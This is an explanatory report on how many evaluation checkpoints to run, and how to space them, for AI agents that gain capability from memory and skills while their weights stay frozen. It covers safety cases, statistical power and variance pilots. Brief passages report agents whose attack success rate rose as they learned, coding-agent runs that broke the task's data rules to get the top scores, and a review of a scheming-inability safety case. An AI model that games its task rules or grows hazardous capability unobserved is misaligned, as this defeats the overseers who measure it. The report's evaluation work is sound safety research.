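# Choosing the number and spacing of evaluation checkpoints for AI agents that learn in use

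## Why an agent that learns in use has to be tested more than once

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, searching the web, editing files and sending messages. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training that don't change in ordinary use. Evaluators have relied on this, because if the weights stay fixed, people use the same model that was tested before release, and the results of one careful test should stay valid until the developer releases a new version.

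Many agents now keep notes on what worked, records of past attempts, and small programs they can reuse in later tasks. This material becomes part of the model's input and changes how the agent behaves. After a thousand tasks, an agent may therefore be able to do things it couldn't do at first, even though nobody has retrained it. A test at release measures only what the agent can do at that point, so finding out what it can do later requires more tests. Each test uses compute, so evaluators have to decide how many to run, how far apart to space them, and how thorough to make them.

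### How capability grows on fixed weights

*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes agent memory as a repository outside the model, whose parameters stay frozen. The simplest designs in the survey store past attempts almost word for word. Others have the model criticise an attempt and keep the corrected version, and the most elaborate compare many similar attempts to extract a general rule. *ReasoningBank* (2025) presents a memory of such rules, drawn from an agent's successes and failures, and reports consistent gains. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) uses the term "test-time learning" for this ability to acquire new skills during deployment without additional training.

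*From Memory to Skills* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns an agent's notes into skills. At each step, the agent records the situation, its action, the result and its own comment. When the episode ends, the system uses the final outcome to assign a value to every step. If similar valuable steps appear in enough separate episodes, a language model writes them up as a procedure, with conditions for when it applies. A procedure that stays stable and shows a positive estimated gain then becomes a callable skill. Between no accumulated experience and the full amount, the success rate rose by 17.00 percentage points in mathematics, 15.39 in software engineering and 13.84 in information retrieval, all on an unchanged base model. Some of the team work for MemTensor, the company that publishes the code, so an outside replication would be useful.

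Other agents rewrite their own software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started from one simple coding agent running on a frozen model. In each of 80 iterations, the system picked an earlier version of the agent from an archive. That version read its own test logs, proposed an improvement and edited its code, and the system tested the result. The success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The system also used SWE-bench results to choose which versions to build on, so some of the gain may come from fitting to those particular problems, though Zhang and colleagues found that the improvements carried over to other models and benchmarks. Searching an archive of versions also differs from one agent learning in ordinary use. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a similar gain for another agent that edits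 its own codebase, from 17% to 53% on a random subset of the same problems.

These gains are all on ordinary work, and none of the experiments measured whether such practice also raises a hazardous capability, such as breaking into computer systems. The nearest evidence concerns transfer between ordinary domains. When Tang and colleagues gave an agent memory and skills from a different domain before it began learning the target one, it scored 2.56 to 5.13 points higher in all six pairings they tried. This modest gain makes growth in a related hazardous skill plausible but does not show how fast it would happen. Memory does not always help, however, and *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) documents agents with frozen weights that degrade as their memory drifts.

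### What a test at release can support

Developers increasingly justify releasing a system with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable in a given use. The simplest kind is the inability argument, which Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) put as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards" in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. In their template for cyberattacks, the developer identifies how the system could help an attacker, chooses test tasks that stand in for the skills involved, and works out what score would amount to real help. That score is the threshold at which the safety claim fails. If the system scores below it and the tasks are good stand-ins, the claim holds.

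The argument also depends on evidence that the evaluators drew out everything the system could do. A weak prompt or a missing tool can make a capable system look incapable, and Goemans and colleagues note that tools and supporting software can raise performance dramatically. Learning in use weakens this evidence, because an agent that writes its own tools after release can keep drawing out its abilities for months on real work.

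Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds as protection against improvements that evaluators failed to find. A conservative threshold can also allow for growth after release, but a margin of ten points covers only ten points of growth. Nobody knows at release whether the agent will gain five points or thirty, and the only way to find out is to measure some growth. The release test therefore supports a claim only about the agent with the memory it had when it was tested.

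External reviewers have found the same gap. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" in the argument meant only the language model or also its long-term memory, tools and surrounding software. They also asked the developer to state and justify how long the argument would remain valid. Under the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, if a model scores below an alert threshold, the developer assumes that models built before the next regular test will also stay below the critical level. The reviewers worried about this assumption because the developer is working to improve many of the relevant abilities in the meantime. With a learning agent, improvement continues during a single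 deployment, between releases.

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), older safety-critical industries maintain a safety case from the start of development to decommissioning. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey with a pool of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) likewise want evaluation to move from one-time measurements to evidence gathered over an agent's life. They are concerned less with growing capability than with stored information that was legitimate at first and becomes unsafe when the agent reuses it in new settings or gives it more authority. A single test at release can miss either change because both happen later.

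An agent's safety-relevant behaviour can change during use. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measured the attack success rate after every 20 steps of learning. Although every experience in memory came from harmless tasks, the rate rose sharply at first and then stayed high, so a single test before learning began would have missed the increase.

### Testing a copy

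The cheapest way to follow an agent would be to watch its scores at work. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, show why that misleads. They ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, covering the months in which it slid towards collapse. The running total of safety violations climbed, but it climbed for an agent without memory as well. The emails themselves had become more numerous and more sensitive. To separate a change in the agent from a change in its work, evaluators have to hold the test fixed, and they have to run it without teaching the agent anything. The procedure goes like this:

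1. The agent works until it reaches a checkpoint, a point in its working life that the evaluators have chosen for a measurement.
2. The evaluators copy its memory, skills and software. The frozen copy is a snapshot.
3. They run the snapshot on a set of test tasks in a sealed environment. One attempt by one snapshot at one task is a trial.
4. The original resumes where it stopped, with no record of the test.

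A copy of the agent has to include its whole state, which Chen and colleagues divide into model parameters, memory and context, tools and skills, and the workflow that routes work between them. A copy that lacks any of these is a different agent. Where an outside company hosts the model, the evaluators cannot copy the weights and can only record which version they called.

The test tasks should be held out, meaning that the agent never meets them in its work and nothing from the trials reaches its memory. Otherwise a higher score at the next checkpoint may only show that the agent remembers the answers. In *Is One Score Enough?*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to the test set they use to track changing memories. Al-Tawaha and colleagues enforce it by making the snapshot's memory read-only during trials. That can be too strict for a capability test, because an agent that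 relies on writing down intermediate results will do worse if it cannot write. It is safer to let each trial write to a scratch copy of the memory and then discard the copy, so that every trial starts from the same state.

For each checkpoint, Al-Tawaha and colleagues reset the agent and replay the first 200, 400 or 600 interactions to reconstruct its memory. Replay is useful when nobody saved copies of the agent along the way. But if a language model writes the memory entries, a second run may produce different ones, leaving the reconstructed agent with a slightly different history from the first run's.

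A lineage is one independent history of an agent, from its starting state through all its later snapshots. Two lineages may begin as identical copies and do the same work, yet one may discover a useful trick at task 50 that the other never finds. Ten snapshots from a single lineage therefore show how that agent developed, but not how the next copy will.

### The growth curve

Scores from successive checkpoints need a model that turns them into a statement about growth. The basic one is a straight line with allowances for luck:

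yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁xⱼ + (uᵢ + vᵢxⱼ) + eᵢⱼ

The score yᵢⱼ of lineage i at checkpoint j is the sum of an average growth line, the lineage's difference from that line, and noise, eᵢⱼ. The average line starts at β₀ and grows by β₁ per unit of experience. The agent's experience by checkpoint j is xⱼ, which could be the number of tasks it has done. In the bracket, uᵢ is how far the lineage starts above or below the average, and vᵢ is how much faster or slower it grows.

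Dong and colleagues use the simplest version of this. They fit a least-squares line to held-out accuracy as memory accumulates and take its slope, with no terms for differences between lineages. A slope above zero means the memory is, on the whole, making the agent better at tasks it has not seen. The line is only a first approximation, because no success rate can exceed 100% and a straight line would be a poor fit for the attack rates that jumped early and then levelled off.

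### How large a change two tests can detect

In a hypothetical example, a software-maintenance agent will work through 1,000 tasks. Its developer tests it on a hazardous-capability suite, which asks it to find and exploit flaws in computer systems. The agent initially succeeds in about 20% of trials, and the developer has set the threshold at 50%. These numbers are invented, but the Darwin Gödel Machine made a gain of the same size without any change to its model's weights. If the agent's success rate rose linearly and reached the threshold at task 1,000, it would gain 3 percentage points per 100 tasks.

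Suppose each checkpoint has 100 trials. The observed success rate will differ from the true rate, typically by about one standard error. For independent trials, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true success rate and n is the number of trials. With p = 0.2 and n = 100, it is 0.04, or 4 percentage points, so a snapshot with a true rate of 20% will usually score between 12% and 28%. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used 40 test inputs at each checkpoint for their office assistants. At the same true rate, 40 trials would give a standard error of 6.3 points.

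If the true rate rises to 30% by a second checkpoint, the second score has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(4.0² + 4.6²), or about 6.1 points. To keep the risk of wrongly declaring a change to no more than 5%, the evaluator needs a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 12 points. The true rise is only 10 points, so the probability of detecting it, called the power of the design, is about 38%. A developer learns very little from a result of "no significant change" here, because the test would miss a real ten-point rise about six times in ten.

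Planners usually calculate the minimum detectable change, the smallest true change that the design detects with 80% power. It equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. For an agent that starts at 20%, with 100 trials at each of two checkpoints, this is about 18 points. At 3 points per 100 tasks, the agent needs nearly 600 tasks to improve that much, and by then it is more than halfway to the threshold. With 400 trials at each checkpoint, the minimum detectable change falls to about 8 points, which the agent gains in about 280 tasks.

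The real figure can be worse, because the formula accounts for random variation between individual trials but not for any error shared by all the trials at one checkpoint. Fitting a line through several checkpoints can improve the figure, because it uses more data than comparing two.

Whoever plans the schedule for this agent has to start by deciding what question the evaluation should answer. Showing that capability is rising, showing that the rise is speeding up, and catching the agent before it reaches 50% require different schedules. The amount of noise determines what any schedule can detect, and the choice of tasks determines whether a higher score means a more dangerous agent. The planner also has to divide the budget between more checkpoints, more trials at each checkpoint and more lineages, and decide whether to space the checkpoints evenly or bunch them along the 1,000 tasks. Before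 the first result comes in, the developer must set an alarm rule that specifies which score, at which checkpoint, obliges somebody to stop the agent or add safeguards, and must decide how often that rule may go off for an agent that has not changed.

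## Fixing the question, the time axis and the scale

An evaluator may want to know whether the agent's capability has changed, how fast it is growing, whether the growth is speeding up, or whether the agent will cross the threshold before the next test. Each question requires estimating a different quantity. In the table, p(x) is the true success rate after x tasks, and the last column gives the values for the software-maintenance agent whose success rate rises linearly from 20% to the 50% threshold.

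| Question | Quantity to estimate | Example agent |
|---|---|---|
| Has capability changed? | The difference p(x₂) − p(x₁) between two checkpoints | 30 points from task 0 to task 1,000 |
| How fast is it growing? | The slope, β₁ | 3 points per 100 tasks |
| Is growth speeding up? | The change in slope per task, which is 2β₂ if the curve has an extra term β₂x² | 0 |
| Will it cross the threshold before the next test? | The probability that p(x) reaches 50% before the next checkpoint | Crossing comes at task 1,000 |

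No schedule is best for all four. Suppose the developer can run 400 trials. Running 200 at task 0 and 200 at task 1,000 measures the total gain with a standard error of 4.5 points, about as precisely as 400 trials can. But a straight line fits any two points, so this schedule can't detect acceleration. To measure that, the developer could run 100 trials at task 0, 200 at task 500 and 100 at task 1,000, then subtract the first half's gain from the second's. The standard error of this difference is about 9 points, and that of the total gain rises to 6.4. For 80% power, the gains in the two halves would have to differ by about 26 points, for example 2 points in the first half and 28 in the second.

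If the agent crosses 50% at task 700, the developer won't find out until task 1,000 under either schedule. To catch the crossing, the developer needs several tests close together as the agent nears the threshold. An evaluator who only wanted the slope would skip all but the last of them. Timmons and Preacher (2015), in *The Importance of Temporal Design*, found a similar conflict in simulated data, where the best spacing for estimating a curve's starting level was not the best for estimating its slope.

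A developer with several questions therefore has to rank them before choosing checkpoints. It also helps to write the model so that the quantity that answers the main question is one of its parameters, an approach Preacher and Hancock (2015) discuss for growth models. For a threshold question, the line can be p(x) = 50% + β₁(x − x*), where x* is the task at which the agent reaches the 50% threshold. Fitting this line gives an estimate of x* with its own margin of error.

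### Tasks, tokens, memory updates or months

Developmental psychologists have to choose whether to plot a child's skill against age or practice. In *Sampling Development*, Adolph and Robinson (2011) describe 12-month-olds at the top of a steep slope. Those who crawl judge correctly what they can descend, while those who have just begun to walk go straight over the edge. The children are the same age, so experience with crawling or walking predicts their behaviour better than age does. Similarly, an evaluator has to choose between calendar time and several measures of an agent's experience.

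The simplest time axis is the number of completed tasks. Dong and colleagues measure held-out accuracy against it and record tokens and running time separately, as resource use. They also rescale the axis so that every run has length one. A slope of 0.10 then means that accuracy rises ten points over the whole run, whether the run has 100 tasks or 1,000, so a planner has to convert the slope to a per-task rate before comparing two agents.

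Two agents that have each done 100 tasks can be in very different states, because tasks are not equally instructive. In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks in two different orders and found that the ranking of the agents changed. They then built sequences of 100 tasks, some in which 70% of the tasks helped with a chosen test task and others in which 70% interfered with it, and repeated the test task during each sequence. On coding tasks, one agent that retrieves records of past work fell on average 5.3 points below its early score after the mostly helpful sequences and 16.2 points below it after the mostly interfering ones. Evaluators should therefore record what kinds of tasks an agent did as well as how many.

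Counting tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, gives long tasks more weight. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that equal volumes of text can hold different amounts of useful information. An agent that reads the same error log fifty times adds many tokens but may learn nothing.

Memory updates are the unit of time most closely tied to learning, but their number depends on how the software stores attempts. *Hybrid Self-evolving Structured Memory for GUI Agents* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. The system merges similar attempts, so 2,883 successful attempts became 1,858 memory entries, and the number of entries grows more slowly as attempts accumulate. If an agent on such a system improved steadily per task, its improvement per memory entry would appear to speed up.

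If agents share a memory, the evaluator also has to decide whether to count tasks per agent or across all agents. In an experiment in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents that pooled their memories reached a running success rate of 0.62 after 50 questions each, while one agent working alone needed 500 questions. Sharing made learning ten times faster per agent, but the total number of questions was the same. If ten copies of the software-maintenance agent share a memory, they reach 1,000 tasks in total when each has done 100.

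An agent's progress can appear to accelerate over calendar time even when it learns at a constant rate per task. Suppose the example agent still gains 3 points per 100 tasks, but its users send it 100 tasks in the first month, 200 in the second, 300 in the third and 400 in the fourth. Its success rate starts at 20% and rises by 3, 6, 9 and 12 points in successive months, reaching 23%, 29%, 38% and 50%. Someone who sees 38% after the third month and expects another 9-point gain will forecast 47% and let the agent keep running, but it will reach 50%, which meets the threshold.

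Monthly tests would also be badly placed here. The first comes after 100 tasks and the last after a gap of 400, so the longest stretch without a test falls just before the crossing. Triggering tests by task count and forecasting usage separately works better. The developer still needs the calendar, because people take weeks to add safeguards however busy the agent is. Logging all four measures takes almost no effort, so the developer should record them at every checkpoint and fit the curve against tasks. If the underlying model is replaced, the developer should start a new curve. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, estimates that the speed at which new models learn during a task doubles about every three months, and on a calendar axis that improvement would look like learning by the agent.

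### The same growth on three scales

The example agent's success rate rises in a straight line when measured in percentage points. Statisticians often measure a success rate by its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which equal zero at 50% and have no upper or lower limit. A third measure is task length, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes in 50% of attempts. On a logarithmic scale, an increase from 15 to 30 minutes is the same size as one from 30 to 60.

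A second agent might also go from 20% to 50% in 1,000 tasks, but with its log-odds of success rising in a straight line. We can add task lengths by assuming that each test task would take a skilled person an hour and that the agent's odds of success double whenever the length of task it can handle doubles.

| Tasks done | Success rate | Gain in points | Log-odds | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
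| 0 | 20.0% | | −1.39 | 15 min |
| 250 | 26.1% | 6.1 | −1.04 | 21 min |
| 500 | 33.3% | 7.2 | −0.69 | 30 min |
| 750 | 41.4% | 8.1 | −0.35 | 42 min |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 8.6 | 0.00 | 60 min |

This agent's growth accelerates when measured in percentage points or minutes of task length, but is constant when measured in log-odds or the logarithm of task length. The original agent improves steadily in percentage points but slows down in log-odds, gaining 0.77 in the first half and 0.62 in the second. At task 500, the two agents differ by less than 2 points, which is smaller than the standard error of about 3.4 points that remains even with 200 trials. A claim that growth is accelerating is therefore incomplete unless the evaluator names the scale and the time axis.

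The other questions depend less on the scale. A rise in success rate is also a rise in log-odds, and an agent that reaches the 50% threshold on one scale reaches it on the other. But forecasts do depend on the scale. Suppose an evaluator knows that an agent's true success rate was 20% at the start and 35% at task 500. If the rate rises linearly in percentage points, it will reach 50% at task 1,000. If it rises linearly in log-odds, it will reach 50% at about task 900. A next test at task 950 would be in time under the first assumption but late under the second.

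Percentage points also make improvement look smaller near 0% and 100%. A rise of two units in log-odds takes an agent from 27% to 73%, but from 0.25% to only 1.8%. Even after the second rise, an evaluator running 100 trials would expect fewer than two successes and have a 16% chance of seeing none. The agent then seems to improve suddenly once its success rate rises well above 0%, although it may have been improving steadily for months. Improvement is hard to see near 100% for the same reason, which is why Yang and colleagues removed tasks that strong models already solved.

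Which of two published gains is larger depends on the scale. In *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026), accuracy rose from 37.8% to 52.4% as the agent's pool of experience grew from nothing to 1,000 tasks. In *FLEX* (2025), accuracy on training problems rose from 81.2% to 94.2% as a library of experience grew from 1,001 to 1,904 items. The first gain is larger in percentage points, 14.6 against 13.0. The second is more than twice as large in log-odds, 1.32 against 0.59, because the failure rate fell by over two thirds in *FLEX* and by less than a quarter in the other paper. The tasks differ, and training accuracy may overstate what an agent can do on new problems, so these figures cannot be used to rank the two systems.

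*EdgeBench* offers some evidence about which scale makes growth simple. It gave five models at least 12 hours on each of 134 long tasks and tracked the best score so far. The average score S after t hours followed

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid the time at which the agent reaches half of it, and β the steepness. Rearranged, the log-odds of S/S_max equal β(ln t − ln t_mid), a straight line against the logarithm of time. On ordinary axes, the same curve slows from the beginning if β is 1 or less, and first speeds up and then slows if β is greater.

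The fit was very close, and curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the remaining 5.5 hours to within about a point. But a best-so-far score cannot fall, and averaging 134 such scores smooths out most irregularities. Curves for single tasks had long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. The agents were also learning within one task, which may differ from building up a memory across many. Log-odds are a reasonable default for fitting a growth curve, partly because the fitted line then cannot predict a success rate above 100%. The evaluator should fit the curve to the counts of successes and failures with logistic regression, since a score of 0 out of 100 has no finite log-odds.

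### How sparse testing distorts the shape

The best demonstration is *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* (Adolph, Robinson and colleagues, 2008), in which the parents of 11 infants recorded every day which of 32 motor skills, such as sitting, standing and walking, their child had performed. The skill appeared abruptly in only 41 of the 261 usable series (15.7%). In the rest, it switched between present and absent 13 times on average.

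The researchers then deleted days to simulate less frequent observation, using every possible starting day and filling each gap with the last recorded value. With weekly observations, about half of the irregular series looked like a single switch from absent to present. With monthly observations, 92.7% of all the series looked abrupt. At 30-day intervals, the estimated start of stable performance was wrong by 15 days on average, and 59% of the estimates were late.

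Infrequent measurement can have the opposite effect on continuous scores, making sudden changes look gradual. Adolph and colleagues cite studies of children's height, in which daily measurement reveals spurts of up to 1.65 cm in one day between long periods without growth. Quarterly measurement turns these into the smooth curve of a growth chart. In an agent's record, a sparse log of "above threshold" and "below threshold" will make change look too abrupt, and a sparse series of success rates will make it look too smooth.

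Agent studies contain similar cases. The website agent in *Hybrid Self-evolving Structured Memory for GUI Agents* succeeded on 19.5% of shopping tasks with 500 stored attempts, 31.7% with 1,000 and 63.4% with 8,000. The paper's text cites these three results as evidence that larger memories keep helping. Its table also lists 63.4% at 2,000 and 65.9% at 5,000, so the success rate on these tasks had stopped rising by 2,000. The percentages fit a set of 41 tasks, which would make the difference between 63.4% and 65.9% a single task.

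Widely spaced tests can also miss a dip. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026), success on web tasks fell when the agents had half of the full memory, then recovered to 20.9% with all of it, compared with 18.2% with no memory. The paper suggests that a half-full memory offers plausible but unhelpful examples. These results average five random selections of memories, so they deserve more trust than the dip in *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026). There, success was 46.8% with 20 stored experiences, 43.2% with 30 and 48.0% with 50. That drop could be noise, although it disappeared when the agent could retrieve more experiences at a time. Testing only at 20 and 50 experiences would have missed it.

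### Planning before the curve is known

Collins and Graham (2002), in *The effect of the timing and spacing of observations in longitudinal studies*, argue that researchers should fit the timing of observations to the process they are measuring, and call for "explicit justification" of the intervals. In one of their examples, as Timmons and Preacher report it, monthly data on teenagers' first use of drugs show separate stages for alcohol, tobacco and marijuana, but the tobacco stage disappears with data every ten months.

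Matching the spacing of checkpoints to the learning curve is circular, because evaluators have to choose a spacing before they can learn the curve's shape. Engineers recording sound avoid this problem by following a theorem that requires sampling at more than twice the highest frequency present. As Adolph and colleagues point out, that rule applies to a wave whose highest relevant frequency is known in advance, and developmental change rarely takes that form.

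Collins and Graham answer that power analysis has the same difficulty, because it requires a guess about the size of an effect that no one has yet measured. Researchers learned to base that guess on theory, earlier studies and pilots. Adolph and Robinson are less hopeful, and say they cannot offer an equivalent of power analysis for sampling intervals because too little is known about rates of change. They recommend starting with widely spaced observations to get a rough sketch, then sampling more densely wherever the sketch shows change. They admit that the sketch can be misleading, as it was for height. Timmons and Preacher mention the reverse order, with very dense observation in a first study and fewer observations once the shape of change is clear.

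A pilot lineage tested densely over its first tasks can reveal an early jump or dip in an agent's performance, but gives little information about performance at task 800. The planner should therefore also check each candidate schedule against several possible learning curves. For the example agent, five checkpoints could be evenly spaced at tasks 0, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000, or front-loaded at 0, 50, 150, 400 and 1,000. If the agent jumps to 45% within 100 tasks and stays there, the front-loaded schedule shows by task 150 that it is near the threshold, while the even schedule doesn't show this until task 250. If the agent stays at 20% until task 500 and then climbs to 50% by task 700, the even schedule detects the crossing 50 tasks late and the front-loaded schedule detects it 300 tasks late. A developer worried about the threshold should give more weight to the 300-task delay, even if the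 pilot makes a late climb look unlikely.

Unlike infants, agents can be saved and tested later. Adolph and colleagues warn that no analysis can recover detail from observations that nobody made, but a developer can save a snapshot every 25 tasks and test only five of the 41 at first. If two neighbouring checkpoints give surprisingly different scores, the developer can then test the snapshots between them. This can settle the shape of past growth, but it comes too late to warn of a crossing that has already happened. It also depends on keeping the same model available, which may be impossible if an outside company hosts it.

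## Measuring the noise in a pilot

Two neighbouring snapshots can get different scores even if the agent learned nothing between them. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, compared two set-ups of a coding agent on five tasks and found one ahead by 0.054 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.300 on one of the tasks. After three more runs of each set-up, the overall lead was 0.0035, too small to tell from zero. The lead on that one task, which had come from a single unusually low score, had vanished.

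A developer can guard against such accidents with a pilot, a small study that measures how much scores vary while capability stays the same. The pilot has to measure evaluation noise, checkpoint noise and lineage variation separately, because extra trials reduce only evaluation noise.

### Splitting the variance

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, split the variance of an agent's score into two parts:

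Var(score) = σ² + τ²

Here σ² is the variance among repeated tests of the same snapshot, and τ² is the variance among the true success rates of lineages that began alike. For planning checkpoints, it helps to split σ² again:

σ² = v/n + c²

Here v is the variance of a single trial, n is the number of trials, and c is the checkpoint noise. Each trial is scored 1 or 0, so v = p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. That gives 0.16 for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time and 0.25 for one that succeeds half the time. Zeng and colleagues have no separate term for c, so their τ includes any error shared by all the tests of one snapshot.

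| Source of variation | More trials per checkpoint | More checkpoints | More lineages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation noise, v/n | Reduces it | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Checkpoint noise, c² | No effect | Reduces it | Reduces it if each lineage has its own test day |
| Lineage variation, τ² | No effect | No effect | Reduces it |

The table describes the error in an estimate of average growth. More checkpoints reduce checkpoint noise only if the errors at different checkpoints are independent. If the company that hosts the model changes it halfway through the schedule, all later scores shift together, and extra checkpoints won't help.

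### Retesting one snapshot

To measure evaluation noise, evaluators run one snapshot through the same test suite several times, close together and on the same machines. If the M scores are y₁ to y_M and their mean is ȳ, the estimated variance is

s² = Σ(yₖ − ȳ)² / (M − 1)

With several snapshots, evaluators can average the variances.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies between runs. They combined three models with two agent programs and two settings for randomness, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of SWE-bench, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The standard deviation between runs of the same combination was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

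One of the two settings was a temperature of 0, at which a model should always choose its most likely next word. The runs still varied, because rounding errors and the way servers group requests can change which word ranks highest. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. After "Let me search", the model looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while after "Let me check" it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

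The number of runs needed to tell two fixed agents apart, with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, is

N = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the true difference. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Since each run has 500 trials, the second comparison costs 36,000 trials for the pair.

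The spread in this study was smaller than the formula for independent trials predicts. For one agent with a success rate of 31.4%, √(p(1 − p)/500) gives 2.1 percentage points, but the measured standard deviation was 1.0. The formula assumes that each run draws a new random set of 500 tasks, whereas every run used the same ones. An agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others, and those tasks add little variation between runs. If evaluators keep the same tasks at every checkpoint, p(1 − p) is therefore a cautious value for v, and pairing results task by task can recover some of the lost precision.

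The agents in this study kept their whole conversation in context. An agent that summarises its history or retrieves selected memories may vary more.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports repeated runs of a single task. A coding agent had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The score, measured on a million flights the agent never saw, was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Six pairings of an agent program with a model each did the task 52 times.

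The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared averages of three runs for two pairings on the same model, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws. They estimate that telling apart the agents they observed would take 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. These figures come from a single task, so other tasks may need far more or far fewer runs.

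The standard error of the scoring was about 0.0005, roughly one-twentieth of the differences between runs, so scoring the same finished program again would have barely reduced the noise. Evaluators have to run new attempts to reduce it. They should also read the most extreme attempts before calculating a variance. Ten of the 312 runs had broken the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores, and removing those ten lowered the typical standard deviation from 0.0133 to 0.0107.

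### Retesting on other days and machines

If evaluators run all their retests in one afternoon, they'll miss checkpoint noise entirely. To measure it, they have to test the same snapshot on several days, with the normal set-up work each time, and compare the daily scores. Some of the variation between days is ordinary trial luck, which they subtract:

c² = (variance of the daily scores) − v/n

Published studies show that scores vary between occasions, but give only a rough idea of how much. *GardenBench* (2026) repeats the same tasks every day and reports fluctuations large enough to change the ranking of models, though chance differences between trials could cause some of that. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) collected 6,930 answers to one task and found no long-term drift, but average scores differed between days of the week, and the pattern over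 the day seemed to differ by weekday.

A change by the model's host can distort results more. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested several hosted GPT models on the same prediction tasks over 18 months. One model's prediction error varied by as much as 43%, which the study attributes to an undocumented update on one day in November 2024. To someone evaluating a learning agent, such a jump would look like sudden progress or decline.

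The configuration of the evaluator's computers can also move scores on coding benchmarks by several percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). An agent that runs out of memory or time fails a task it could otherwise have completed. To address this in version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a collection of difficult command-line tasks, the maintainers first ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than the tasks needed. They then chose limits that didn't affect the results, and the new version has fewer timeouts and errors.

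Developers can remove some checkpoint noise by keeping the machines, limits and model version the same throughout. Since a snapshot doesn't change in storage, they can also test every snapshot at the same hour on the same weekday, so that any weekly pattern affects all the scores equally. But in the pilot they should vary whatever they won't be able to control later, or their estimate of c will be too low.

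### Starting several agents alike

For lineage variation, the developer starts several identical agents, lets each one learn separately, and tests each resulting snapshot M times. The averages will differ partly because of evaluation noise, so the estimate subtracts it:

τ² = (variance of the lineage averages) − σ²/M

Suppose the averages have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each comes from four tests with σ = 4. Noise alone would give them a standard deviation of 4/√4 = 2 points, so τ = √(3² − 2²), or about 2.2 points. The number under the square root can be negative, as it was for 9 of the 117 combinations of method, model and benchmark in Zeng and colleagues' study. In those cases the study records τ as zero, which means only that it couldn't detect a difference between lineages.

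An experiment by Zeng and colleagues is the largest source of such estimates. They tested seven methods that improve an agent without changing its model, by rewriting its prompts, skills, memories or supporting software. They tried these on up to six models and four benchmarks, usually with eight lineages per combination and 8 or 16 tests of each final version. In total they ran 1,030 lineages and over two million test attempts.

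They found that σ ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 points and τ from 0 to 12.3. *ReasoningBank*, whose memory stores rules drawn from successes and failures, is the most similar of the seven to an agent that learns from ordinary work. Its lineages differed by 0 to 3.9 points, but they had learned from only 18 to 100 tasks, so lineages that have learned from 1,000 could differ more.

Zeng and colleagues saw lineages separate in this way when they retested the intermediate versions from two other methods. τ started at zero, because all the lineages began from the same version, and reached about 2 to 5 points by the last round. Zeng and colleagues compare the process to a random walk, in which each round adds another random step.

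A short pilot will underestimate how much lineages vary later in an agent's life. If τ is 2 points at task 250 and lineages drift apart as a random walk, τ will be 4 points at task 1,000, because the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of tasks. If each lineage instead has its own constant rate of learning, as in the straight-line growth model, τ will be 8 points. Testing the pilot lineages at two or more ages helps show which assumption is closer.

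### One snapshot or a type of agent

A developer with a single agent may only need to know whether that agent has improved. The developer then compares two snapshots from the same lineage, and the uncertainty comes from σ² alone. A developer with thousands of customers, each with a copy that builds its own memory, needs to know how agents of this type develop, so the uncertainty also depends on τ².

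To compare two types of agent, Zeng and colleagues use

N ≥ 2((z₁₋α⁄₂ + z₁₋β)/Δ)² (τ² + σ²/M)

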